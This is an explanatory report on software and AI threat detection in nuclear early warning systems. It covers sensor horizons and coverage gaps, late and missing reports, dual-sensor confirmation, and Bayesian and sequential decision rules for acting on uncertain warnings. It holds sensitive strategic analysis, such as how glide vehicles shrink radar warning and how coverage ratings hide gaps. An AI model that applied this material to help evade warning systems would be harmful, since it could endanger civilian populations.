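# AI threat detection in early warning systems when sensor data are incomplete or late

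## How early warning works and where its data fall short

An early warning system consists of the sensors, software and people that detect an attack under way and report it in time for a response. The best-known systems watch for nuclear missiles. The United States turned on its first missile-warning radars in the early 1960s and began launching its long-running series of infrared warning satellites in 1970. Russia also uses both satellites and radars. Other systems watch for aircraft, or for the shorter-range missiles that armies fire at bases and cities in conventional wars. In all of these systems, the sensors register only part of a flight, sometimes late, and somebody has to decide what the incomplete data mean while the object is still on its way.

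Software does a growing share of early warning work, and it can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening, and a missed detection is a failure to report a real attack in time. Between nuclear-armed states, either could be catastrophic, and designers can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. No government has published a record of how a modern AI system performed during a real nuclear alarm, so the evidence on how one would perform is indirect. This section starts with the physics of the sensors because software cannot recover data they never collected.

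### One missile, from launch to impact

An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its rocket motors for a few minutes and then coasts through space towards a target thousands of kilometres away. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute how the American system would handle one fired from Russia. Bruce Blair had been a missile launch officer, but much of the procedure is secret and his times are estimates.

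Within about a minute of launch, an infrared satellite detects the booster's hot plume and alerts several command posts at once. The most important are NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command for aerospace warning, and Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. By minute 4, their warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. If their confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes 4 and 9, and the head of Strategic Command briefs him on his options by minute 10.

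A missile's motors burn for only 4 to 7 minutes. Once they stop, there is no plume for the satellites to track. Ground radars pick up the missile between minutes 10 and 15. On Blair's figures, that leaves a gap of 3 to 11 minutes in which the system receives no new data and software projects the missile's path from its last known position and velocity. This is possible because gravity is almost the only force acting on a coasting object, so its position and velocity at burnout determine the rest of its flight. But small errors in those values grow along the way. For a 10,000 km flight on the path that needs least energy, the standard ballistic equations give a burnout speed of about 7.2 km/s, and an error of 10 metres per second in the estimate of that speed shifts the predicted impact point by some 60 km. With an error that large, the system can still distinguish a missile headed for Europe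 from one headed for North America, but it may not be able to distinguish an attack on a missile field from one on a city an hour's drive away.

When the radars detect the warheads, the teams confirm the attack and computers refine the predicted targets. The president must then give the order by about minute 17 for the land-based missiles to leave their silos before the first warheads arrive, between minutes 27 and 30.

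Decision time is the interval between a credible warning and the last moment at which a leader can still order a response, so its length depends on what counts as credible. Blair's timeline allows about 13 minutes counting from the first confidence report at minute 4, but between 2 and 7 counting from the radar warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, estimates that a leader would have at best 2 to 3 minutes to weigh options during a missile flight of about 30 minutes. It also puts the launch procedure at 2 minutes for US land-based missiles and 12 for submarine-launched ones, so the choice of weapon can move the deadline by 10 minutes.

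### The horizon

Ground radars come in so late because radio waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them. For a radar on the ground and an object at altitude h, the greatest distance at which the object is in view, measured along the ground, is

d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. Take a warhead at 1,000 km, roughly the height it reaches in the middle of an intercontinental flight. The angle comes to 30.2 degrees and the distance to about 3,360 km. At 7 km/s the warhead is then 8 minutes from the radar. Now take an object at 40 km. The angle shrinks to 6.4 degrees and the distance to about 710 km, and even at a slower 5 km/s the object is less than two and a half minutes away.

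Forty kilometres is the sort of height at which a hypersonic glide vehicle flies. A rocket lifts the vehicle and releases it, and it then skims through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, steering as it goes. Real radars do worse against it than the formula suggests. If the lowest beam points 3 degrees above the horizontal, to stay clear of hills and ground echoes, the detection range for the high warhead drops by about a tenth, to 3,040 km. For the glide vehicle it drops by more than a third, to 450 km, or 90 seconds of flight. (The bending of radio waves in air gives a little of this back.)

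Governments build radars far forward to detect missiles that are still below the horizon at home. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) lists US sites that include Greenland, England and Alaska. A radar in Greenland can detect a warhead bound for Chicago long before it arrives, which is why 12 to 20 minutes remain at radar detection in Blair's timeline, rather than 8. Blair told the NZ Herald that if North Korea launched a missile, two radar sites in Alaska would detect it within a few minutes. Forward siting helps less against a glide vehicle, because its operators can steer it around a radar whose position they know.

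A submarine-launched ballistic missile coasts like an intercontinental one but starts closer to its target. If we ignore the Earth's curvature and the time the motors burn, a missile launched at 45 degrees takes √(2d/g) to travel a distance d, where g is 9.8 m/s². The flight takes about 11 minutes for 2,000 km and 13 for 3,000 km. Postol (2022) estimated that Russian leaders would have 7 to 8 minutes of radar warning of American submarine-launched missiles, a third to a quarter of the warning that US leaders can expect. Blair thought that stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets.

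| Weapon | Flight time | First infrared detection | Time left when a ground radar picks it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 27–30 min (Blair) | about 1 min after launch | 12–20 min, with forward radars |
| Submarine-launched missile, 2,000–3,000 km | about 11–13 min | about 1 min, if satellites cover the launch area | 7–8 min (Postol, for Russia) |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle, 8,000 km at 5 km/s | about 27 min | about 1 min, for the booster only | under 2.5 min, for a radar near the target |

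The glide vehicle, then, does not arrive much sooner than a ballistic warhead. What it takes away is the radar's share of the warning.

Satellites can detect a missile in the first minutes of flight, while it is still below a ground radar's horizon. The early American radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive (2019), and infrared satellites brought the first warning almost back to the moment of launch. A satellite at about 22,000 miles keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and always has some 40 per cent of the surface in view. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) says this wide view is why the United States decided, in the 1960s and 1970s, to put missile warning in space. The newer US satellites can scan a wide territory and watch one area closely at the same time, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Satellites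 also show where a missile came from, which a radar operator can only work out backwards from its track. Time's *What If Hawaii's False Missile Alert Had Been Real?* says they are designed to identify the launch site, trajectory and potential target within seconds. That is right about the launch site, but nobody can pin down the target while the motor is still burning, because the missile can still change where it will land.

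Present satellites have trouble with glide vehicles, which are much dimmer than boosters. According to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Pentagon plans at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbits, partly to follow such vehicles by the heat they pick up in the atmosphere. Hundreds are needed because each satellite sees only a small part of the Earth and moves quickly over it. By the horizon formula, a satellite at 1,000 km has a circle of 3,360 km radius in view, about 7 per cent of the Earth's surface, and any one place stays in view for only about 10 minutes.

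### How the data fall short

Coverage has gaps even within a sensor's range. Satellites over the equator view the Arctic at a poor angle, so the United States also uses satellites in highly elliptical orbits to cover the polar regions. Postol inferred from the orbits of Russia's newest satellites that they still view launch areas edge-on, so that a missile's plume stands out against dark space, and that Russia had given up using this method for general global surveillance. According to CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control*, trade-offs in frequency and power can limit a ground-based radar to either tracking objects or distinguishing warheads from everything else, which increases the number of radars a country needs.

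Official ratings can hide gaps in sensor coverage. Under a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, a sensor system receives the top rating, green, once it covers 75 per cent of a threat area, so a quarter of the area can be uncovered while the system is rated green. Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, worked from this instruction, which the institute obtained in 2018 under freedom-of-information law. The command may have replaced it since.

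A single satellite records a hot spot's direction and its motion across the image, but not its distance. GAO explains that ground software needs images of the same object from different angles before it can combine two-dimensional tracks into a three-dimensional path. For regional missile warning, Strategic Command's instruction requires this stereo coverage of an entire area before the satellite system counts as fully capable there.

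Reports also arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. A warhead moving at 7 km/s is 70 km past the position given in a report that is 10 seconds old. If tracking software treats that report as current, the object seems to jump backwards and the estimate of its speed goes wrong. The software has to either discard the report or use its time stamp to insert it at the moment of measurement and recompute everything since. As a precaution, the US network sends each report over a fast link and again over a slower one built to survive attack, and a filter must then delete the second copy. Strategic Command also uses the term "double release" for the error in which one unit reports a single missile under two track numbers, so that a commander would see two missiles.

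Sensors can also stop working. Regional warning units must immediately report any outage that lasts, or looks likely to last, more than two minutes. A warhead travels 840 km in that time. Hayes reports that burst water pipes at Strategic Command's headquarters caused significant outages in December 2010 and January 2011. Sensors can also be attacked. On the first day of the 2026 conflict with Iran, an Iranian attack damaged the large American-made early warning radar in Qatar and hit at least one of its three arrays, according to The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. KQ2, a local US news outlet, also reported satellite images of the damage. If the arrays divide the compass equally, losing one leaves a 120-degree gap. It is unclear whether the radar still works, and The Aviationist (2026) noted that photographs from April did not settle the question.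 Satellites are harder to reach, but those in high orbit are few and their positions are predictable. GAO reports that the Pentagon is concerned about Chinese directed-energy weapons and electronic warfare, including jamming.

Even a complete and timely report can be ambiguous. Auroras and solar glare can resemble a launch, jet afterburners give off strong heat, and a rocket carrying a weather satellite starts out much like a missile. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles that did not exist. Even a correct detection provides a good deal of information about the rocket motor but none about whether the warhead is nuclear. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, a short overview from a German research institute, adds that the measurements used to identify a missile, such as brightness and size, vary continuously. Someone therefore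 has to choose where to draw the line between "missile" and "not a missile". Classification is harder in wartime because there are many more launches to sort. Hayes cites 6 to 20 missiles as a typical count for a quiet shift at the US satellite control base in Colorado, compared with the hundreds that combatants may fire in a day in recent wars.

### What the software does

The software has five tasks, and engineers automated the first two, detection and tracking, long ago. Detection means picking an event out of background noise. The computer traditionally does this with a threshold, flagging any spot that is bright enough for long enough. Tracking means linking successive reports into the estimated path of one object. The usual method predicts where the object should be when the next report arrives, compares the prediction with the report, and corrects the estimate according to how reliable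 each is assumed to be. When no report arrives, the software keeps predicting, and the margin of error widens. Sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one estimate, follows the same logic.

Classifying means identifying the type of object. Fixed rules do this too, by comparing features such as burn time, brightness and acceleration with stored profiles of known missiles. Classification fails more easily than tracking because an unfamiliar missile has no stored profile and a short track may match several profiles. Strategic Command lists "event mistyping" as a separate error and notes that the assigned type prompts specific actions higher up the chain of command.

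Assessing intent means working out who is attacking whom, and whether this is an attack at all. Computers predict the point and time of impact, but people have made the judgement, and they can weigh things no sensor measures, such as whether there is a crisis, whether anyone announced a test, and whether the number of missiles makes sense as a first strike. The last task is recommending a response. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe software in US command centres that quickly sets out options and their consequences for leaders, and they stress that it does not decide on a launch.

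Machine learning replaces rules written by engineers with functions fitted to examples. This could improve the first three tasks. A fitted function can detect faint combinations of features that no one thought to write a rule for, and it may identify an object from the first part of its track, sooner than fixed rules could. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to speed up fusion, separate warheads from decoys and cut false alarms, though they say they are inferring this from public documents about a largely classified system.

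Nobody has a recording of a large nuclear attack, so developers must train models on test flights, space launches, regional wars and simulations. A real attack would come from an opponent with a strong incentive to make it look different. Engineers call such a difference between training data and the data met in use a distribution shift, and it matters most during an attack, the event the system exists to detect. Learned models are also harder to inspect than fixed thresholds. When a threshold trips, an operator can look up which value crossed which line. A learned model gives a score, often without a reason that a person could check in two minutes. The bidt overview says that staff can only believe what the machine delivers. That is a fair description when they have no second sensor to consult, but an overstatement when they do.

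### Whether to wait for a second sensor

Strategic Command concedes in its instruction that operators can adjust the software's rate of false reports but never bring it to zero, and it accepts different rates for different threats. Regional missiles arrive so quickly that theatre commanders have accepted more false reports in exchange for speed, under a policy they call "assured" warning. In peacetime, an operator in that regional system must take two separate actions to release a missile report. In a crisis, the site commander may cut this to one, which removes the check when a mistake would do the most harm. For attacks on North America, Strategic Command requires "unambiguous" information. The instruction repeats that word so often that Hayes wonders whether the people who use it have lost touch with how degraded real information is.

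The main safeguard on the nuclear side is dual phenomenology, the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellite and radar, must both confirm an attack. Different kinds of sensor tend to fail for different reasons. Solar glare, for example, can trigger an infrared sensor but returns no radar echo. If each network falsely reported an attack on one day in a thousand (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, both would do so on the same day about once in a million days. Two infrared satellites at different angles do not satisfy the rule, even if they locate a target precisely, because the same cause can trigger false reports from both. Errors are also not independent if both reports pass through the same faulty computer on their way to the commander, so false reports could coincide more often than this calculation suggests.

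Published accounts differ on how strictly the United States applies the rule. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. In Blair's timeline, officers notify the president from minute 4, well before any radar could confirm an attack. The most likely explanation is that infrared evidence alone is enough to start the conference, but no one calls the attack confirmed until a second sensor detects it.

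The time left after waiting for that confirmation depends on the weapon. For an intercontinental missile, a president has 2 to 7 minutes, by Blair's figures. For a submarine-launched missile aimed at Russia, radar gives 7 to 8 minutes of warning, less than the 10 or so that the American procedure, as Blair describes it, takes from the president's order to the last silo launch. For a glide vehicle approaching a radar near its target, the second sensor reports when the weapon is about to land. A government that fears losing its missiles in their silos then has to act on data from one kind of sensor or wait for the explosions.

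Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons on sensor evidence, before any incoming warhead has exploded. The National Security Archive notes that the Cold War Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" in the same words, although in Blair's account commanders used it for a launch that waited for confirmation. American officials disagreed about the idea from the start. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, confer with the president, and launch all the alert bombers and many of the missiles, but by one account he firmly opposed ever launching missiles on warning. A National Security Council study from the same period cast doubt on whether the new radars would give high-confidence warning, and noted that bombers, unlike missiles, can turn back. In 1979 White House aide William Odom argued that the warning systems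 were still not good enough to show that American missiles were under attack. He advised dropping the option, but the Carter administration kept it. Under Ronald Reagan, official policy became not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but to leave Soviet planners unsure whether the United States might use it. Remarks by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia has a similar posture.

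## What decision theory says about acting on an uncertain warning

A government that has one sensor's report, and may not have time to wait for another, must judge how likely it is that an attack is under way, and how likely an attack must be before a response makes sense. Both calculations take only a few lines, and most of the disagreement is about the numbers that go into them.

### From an alarm to a probability

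In a hypothetical example, an infrared satellite network reports once a day whether an attack is under way. Before seeing the report, analysts assign an attack a prior probability of 1 in 100,000. The network detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack. One morning, it reports an attack.

The probability that the attack is real is about 9 per cent. Over 10 million such days, an attack would occur on 100, and the network would report 99 of those. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms on the other days, so 99 of about 1,099 alarms would be real. The network is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that false alarms still outnumber real ones by about ten to one.

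Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend. The probability of an attack given a report is

P(attack | report) = P(report | attack) × P(attack) / P(report)

and the same equation holds with "no attack" in place of "attack". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(report) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if there is an attack than if there is none. Here it is 0.99 / 0.0001, or 9,900. The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 99,999, so the posterior odds are 0.099, or roughly 1 to 10, which is a probability of 9 per cent.

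Radar engineers usually describe a sensor by its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) explains that these are probabilities of a report given a target, whereas the operator needs the probability of a target given a report. Calculating the second from the first requires a prior, and engineers have long argued about whether they are justified in assuming one.

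If developers train a machine learning classifier on equal numbers of missile launches and harmless events, they build a prior of one half into its scores. A score of 99 per cent then means odds of 99 to 1 if half of all events are launches. If only 1 in 100,000 events is a launch, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.1 per cent. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) showed mathematically how to change the proportion of negative examples in a training set to suit the costs of each error. But he argued that rebalancing the examples has little effect on some common learning methods, so it is usually better to correct the classifier's probabilities after training.

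### How probable is probable enough

Let p be the probability of an attack. Let L_false be the loss from responding to an attack that is not happening, and L_miss the loss from failing to respond to a real one, each compared with the right decision. Responding has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false, and not responding has an expected loss of p × L_miss. Responding is better when the first is smaller than the second, which happens when

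p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for responding is 50 per cent, so a single alarm, which puts the probability of attack at 9 per cent, does not justify a response. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a mistaken response, the threshold falls to 9.1 per cent, almost exactly the probability after a single alarm. If a mistaken response is a thousand times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold rises to 99.9 per cent.

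How probable an attack must be to justify an action depends on the action. Waking a president on a false alarm does very little harm, so a probability far below 1 per cent is enough. Sending up bombers is more disruptive and may alarm the other side but, unlike missiles, bombers can be recalled. The same estimated probability can therefore justify several precautions and still fall far short of justifying a missile launch, which is a good reason for software to report a probability instead of just "attack" or "no attack".

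*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* (Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, 2019) combines the threshold with Bayes' rule in a single test. Under this test, a government should treat an attack as real when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against an attack multiplied by L_false / L_miss. With a prior of 1 in 100,000 and equal losses, the evidence has to be about 100,000 times more probable under attack than under peace, which is about ten times the likelihood ratio of the satellite network's evidence.

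All this assumes p is a real probability. *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, an online textbook chapter, warns that many models rank cases correctly but give scores that do not match frequencies. For example, far more or far fewer than a tenth of the events they score at 10 per cent may turn out to be positive. Developers check this by comparing scores with outcomes over many cases, which they can do for rocket launches but not for nuclear attacks, because there are none to compare with.

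### When a second sensor agrees

Suppose a radar with the same error rates also reports an attack. If its errors are independent of the satellites' errors, the posterior from the first report becomes the prior for the second, and we multiply the odds by 9,900 again. The odds rise from 0.099 to 980, and the probability of an attack from 9 per cent to 99.9 per cent, which is the mathematical case for dual phenomenology.

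Now suppose the radar network repeats 10 per cent of the satellites' false alarms, perhaps because both reports pass through one computer. When the satellites raise a false alarm, the chance that the radar does too rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10. The second likelihood ratio drops to 0.99 / 0.1, or 9.9, and the final probability is about 50 per cent. Overall, the radar still raises a false alarm on only 1 day in 10,000, and a commander would still see two sensors in agreement.

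More sensors do not help if they share the same flaw. If a faulty computer caused a false alarm in every sensor on 1 day in 100,000, as often as an attack occurs, then alarms from ten sensors that all pass through it would still leave the probability of an attack a little under 50 per cent. Agreement between sensors therefore strengthens a warning only to the extent that their errors are independent. Software that multiplies likelihood ratios as if the reports were independent will be most overconfident when all its sensors agree.

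In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs that different people had written to the same requirements would fail independently. According to Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, each of the 27 versions faced a million tests, and many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, for that one problem and with many caveats. Two classifiers trained on the same simulated launches seem at least as likely to share mistakes as the 27 programmers were.

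Independence is very hard to demonstrate by testing. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming it at the very low failure rates that critical systems need. In the example, the two networks would raise a false alarm on the same day about once in 270,000 years if their errors were independent, and about once in 270 years with the 10 per cent flaw. But even the flawed pair would have a better than 85 per cent chance of going 40 years without a joint false alarm, so a clean record would hardly show whether the errors were independent. Engineers have to look for shared causes in the design instead.

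In a 1987 study, Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, called conflicting data "the norm in the warning system", because the sensors were not precise enough or closely enough calibrated with one another to agree. Hayes (2018), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, summarises Carter's warning that too much redundancy could make both false alarms and missed detections more likely, since it adds conflicting reports, more complicated processing and new ways for the whole system to fail at once. A commander must also choose how many sensors have to report an attack before responding. In the example, requiring both doubles the chance of missing an attack, from 1 to 2 per cent, while requiring only one doubles the false alarms.

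### When the error rates are themselves uncertain

Unlike in the cases so far, the error rates of a warning system for nuclear forces are unknown, because there are too few relevant events to estimate them well. In their 1995 paper, *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck ask how to treat uncertainty about the probabilities without abandoning the logic of probability, and whether that uncertainty should matter to someone deciding how to respond.

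One approach is to update in two stages. An analyst lists the competing hypotheses about the underlying situation and gives each a probability. When an alarm arrives, the analyst first revises these probabilities, then works out the probability of attack under each hypothesis and averages the results, weighted by the revised probabilities.

The procedure also works for doubts about a sensor. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the satellite network has an undiagnosed fault that raises its false-alarm rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. After one alarm, the probability of the fault rises from 1 per cent to 48 per cent, because a faulty network is much more likely to raise a false alarm. The probability of attack is 9 per cent if the network is sound and 0.1 per cent if it is faulty. Averaging these two figures, weighted by the probability of each case, gives an overall probability of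 attack of 4.7 per cent.

For this first alarm, an analyst could have reached the same figure by averaging the two false-alarm rates at the start. If the network repeats its report on a fresh scan, an analyst who treats the average rate as fixed will put the probability of an attack at 99.6 per cent. Two-stage updating gives 91 per cent, because a faulty network would also repeat the alarm. The chance that there is no attack is then 9 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent. Uncertainty about the sensor therefore matters most when the evidence for an attack is repeated reports from the same sensor.

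### How long to keep collecting

A tracking system can use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, to decide when it has received enough reports. After each report, the software multiplies the running likelihood ratio by the ratio for that report. It declares an attack if the result rises above an upper threshold, dismisses the event if the result falls below a lower one, and otherwise keeps collecting reports.

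If the designer will accept a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the thresholds are approximately (1 − β) / α for raising an alarm and β / (1 − α) for dismissing the event. To match the satellite network in the example, with α at 1 in 10,000 and β at 1 per cent, they would be 9,900 and 0.01. If each scan of a hot spot changes the ratio by a factor of ten, up or down, the software needs four more positive scans than negative ones to raise an alarm, but only two more negative than positive to dismiss the event. The test ends sooner when the evidence is stronger. When the reports are independent and equally informative, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average.

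Some early classification software, which identifies an object from the first part of its track, uses Wald's test to decide when it has enough data. *Toward Asymptotic Optimality* (2023) describes one such design and the conditions under which the test is optimal. With two classes and independent, identically distributed data, Wald's test is optimal. With more classes or dependent data, it is optimal only in the limit, as the thresholds become very strict and the run of data very long. Missile tracks don't meet the ideal conditions, because the missile's acceleration changes what each scan reveals and sun glint that distorts one scan may well distort the next. A track of a few points is also far from that limit.

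Wald's thresholds stay the same throughout the test, which makes sense only if there is no deadline. *CC-AOS* (2026), a paper on when to stop collecting data, points out that with a deadline, the value of another observation changes with the time remaining. The standard method for handling this is backward induction, in which you work out the best choice at the last possible moment, then the best choice one step earlier given what you would do at the last moment, and so on back to the present.

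A government that considers a missed attack 20 times as bad as a mistaken response would respond if the probability of attack were above 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. After the single alarm discussed earlier, that probability is 9 per cent, so the government would respond if it had to choose now. If the loss from a mistaken response is 1, responding at once has an expected loss of 0.91 and never responding has an expected loss of 1.8. Waiting for a report from an independent radar has an expected loss of only about 0.02, nearly all of it from the small chance that the radar misses a real attack.

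Waiting is therefore 50 times better than responding at once, provided the radar reports in time. The expected loss from waiting rises with the chance that the deadline will pass first, and the two options are equally good when that chance reaches 50 per cent. For an intercontinental missile, on Blair's timeline, radar reports by minute 15 and the deadline is minute 17, so even this government should wait. If the weapon is a glide vehicle that no radar will detect until the last two or three minutes, then by this calculation the government should respond to the satellite warning alone, even though its values and the first alarm are the same as in the missile case.

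Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved a general version with penalties for each moment of delay, for a wrong answer and for missing the deadline, which may itself be uncertain. The best policy still has two thresholds, but they move towards each other as time passes and eventually meet. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) finds that the thresholds also meet in tests with a fixed maximum length. Both take the same value at the final step, so the test has to give an answer. When the two errors carry different losses, the thresholds meet at the action threshold given earlier, L_false / (L_false + L_miss). A deadline can lead a government to act on weaker evidence than it would accept with more time, but it never justifies acting below that threshold.

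Frazier and Yu's result holds only if missing the deadline is at least half as bad as a wrong answer. If missing it is less bad than that, the best choice may be to let the deadline pass, and the range of evidence in which it is better to keep waiting can grow over time. Whether the result applies to launch on warning depends on what a country loses by waiting for the explosions, and strategists disagree about that.

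An early answer may also be worth more than a late one. In *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026) study tests that cap the false-alarm rate even when someone checks the data continuously. They show that when the only goal is to detect a real effect by a fixed deadline, the problem reduces to a classical test with a fixed number of observations. In that case, a test designed for the best long-run performance can do worse. When earlier detection is worth more, the best strategy changes again. Designers of warning software therefore have to decide how much five extra minutes for the president are worth, because that value determines how much evidence the software should collect before it gives an answer.

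### When a missing report is evidence

Sensors also inform by staying silent. The likelihood ratio of silence is the probability of no report if there is an attack, divided by the probability of no report if there is none. Suppose the satellites have raised their alarm and the radar reports nothing. Several situations would look the same on a commander's screen:

| What the radar's silence means | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack (9% before) |
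|---|---|---|
| The radar is working and warheads should be in view | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Warheads should be in view, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that the radar is down | 0.11 | 1% |
| Warheads could not be in view yet | 1 | 9% |
| The radar is down for a known, unrelated reason | 1 | 9% |
| The radar is down without explanation, which is 200 times more likely under attack | 200 | 95% |

Late data fall between these cases. If the warheads in an attack would be equally likely to come into view at any moment between minutes 10 and 15, then detecting none by minute 11 lowers the probability of an attack only from 9 to 7 per cent. If there is still no detection, the probability falls to 4 per cent by minute 13 and 0.1 per cent by minute 15. To make this calculation, software needs data on when each sensor should have reported and whether the sensor was working. Software that treats every missing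 report as "no detection" will dismiss real attacks too early, but software that ignores missing reports altogether will discard the best evidence that an alarm is false.

The inference in the table's last row is the dangerous one. During the Cold War, NORAD considered the threat of sabotage and jamming serious enough to justify treating an unexplained outage as a sign of attack in a nuclear crisis. This reasoning is valid if outages are much more likely during an attack. But the factor of 200 is a guess, and an outage with an innocent cause, such as a burst water pipe, may remain unexplained for some time.

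*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016), which concerns December 1941, is the most detailed study of silence as evidence. It models an intelligence analyst who must decide each day whether to alert a leader or wait. The analyst starts with probabilities for the enemy's intentions, updates them as signals arrive, and projects the crisis forward to see how soon an attack could come. The analyst then chooses the alert and timing with the lowest expected loss. An alert counts as missed if it comes too late for the response to work.

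Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the model to the Japanese carrier force that attacked Pearl Harbor. American listening stations last picked up radio signals that they attributed to the carriers on 26 November. US naval intelligence concluded from the silence that the ships were in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell instead estimated how likely silence was for each place the carriers might be. They put it at 80 per cent for home waters and for open ocean out of range of any target, 50 per cent near a likely target such as Oahu or the Philippines, and 20 per cent near Japan's mandated islands, where ships normally used their radios heavily. On these figures, the silence was evidence against the islands but gave no reason to prefer home waters to open ocean out of range of any target.

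The model also allows for sensor failure. It assumes that one of the two listening stations had a 70 per cent chance of being reliable and the other 90 per cent. If both had failed, silence was equally likely wherever the ships were, so it carried no information about their position. The chance that both had failed was 3 per cent, assuming independent failures.

As the silent days went by, the model gradually shifted probability towards a fast approach to Oahu, but on 5 December it still gave only about a 0.5 per cent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor within four days. Yet the best decision in the model was to issue an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, because the loss assigned to an alert was one hundred-thousandth of the loss assigned to a successful surprise. That ratio made the action threshold so low that a tiny probability of attack was enough to justify an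 alert.

This does not prove that the model would have saved the fleet. The authors admit that they found no record of how American commanders weighed the costs and chose the figures from their own sense of history. They also knew which target mattered, and they assume that war is coming sooner or later, so that "no alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature". That assumption was fair in late 1941 but would be terrible for a nuclear alarm, which usually goes off when nobody is attacking.

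### Where the numbers come from

No country has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945, and no nuclear-armed country has ever suffered one. Analysts therefore cannot estimate the prior probability of an attack by counting past cases, and published estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war rest heavily on judgement. In the example, one satellite alarm implies a 0.1 per cent probability of an attack if the prior is 1 in 10 million, 9 per cent if it is 1 in 100,000, and 91 per cent if it is 1 in 1,000. Analysts' priors could easily shift across that range between a calm period and a serious crisis, even if the sensors detected exactly the same thing.

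Standley and colleagues, at the US National Defense University, tried to derive a prior from history. There has been about one war between states every two years since 1816, which gives a 31 per cent chance of exactly one in a given year. They multiply this by the share of participants that were defending (62 per cent) and the share of wars that involved countries now in NATO (46 per cent) to get an 8.8 per cent chance each year of an attack on NATO. Using that prior, spread evenly over the days of the year, would raise the probability of an attack after one satellite alarm from 9 to 70 per cent. But the data include wars that today's NATO members fought against each other, and none of the wars was a nuclear attack on a nuclear power. Standley and colleagues call this part of their work simplistic.

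A wrong prior is also hard for the people who hold it to notice. The US Navy's war warning of 27 November 1941, reproduced in *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets, but did not mention Hawaii. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* recounts that radar operators on Oahu correctly detected the approaching aircraft on the morning of the attack, but the Army dismissed them as friendly B-17 bombers. If you expect friendly aircraft, a radar contact is nearly as likely without an attack as with one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Blum and Paté-Cornell concede that their model would carry a mistaken prior forward and never reveal the mistake. They also advise analysts to challenge any signal that seems nearly certain, because a single one can overwhelm all the other evidence. The same advice applies to a classifier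 that reports 99.99 per cent.

The losses are no easier to agree on. L_miss is whatever a country loses by responding later instead of now. It excludes the death toll of the incoming attack, because launching missiles does not stop the warheads already in flight. For the United States, the loss is mainly the missiles in silos, which in Hayes's figures for 2018 carried 400 of 1,550 warheads, or 26 per cent. Submarines carried 70 per cent. Carter concluded in the 1980s that enough of the command system would survive a Soviet strike to assure massive retaliation, even if it came late. If he was right, the United States would lose fairly little by waiting and could lose everything by launching mistakenly, so its threshold for launching on warning should be extremely high. If a mistaken launch is more than 980 times as bad as a late response, even two independent sensors in agreement are not enough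 to justify launching. A state with few submarines, or one that expects the first strike to kill its leaders, may expect to lose more by waiting.

Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that leaders who wait for certainty can bring on disaster, citing Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Both cases support her point about precautions such as mobilising troops or sending ships to sea, but they do not carry over to launching nuclear missiles, where acting on a false alarm would do far more harm.

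Data on past wars don't settle how large the expected loss from a missed attack is. Standley and colleagues note that researchers often fit war deaths with a power law, a curve on which very large wars are rare but not rare enough to keep the average finite. If the expected loss were infinite, the threshold for responding would be zero, and any alarm would justify a response. They use another curve that fits about as well and gives a finite average. The threshold therefore depends on the shape of the curve beyond the deadliest wars on record, where there are no data.

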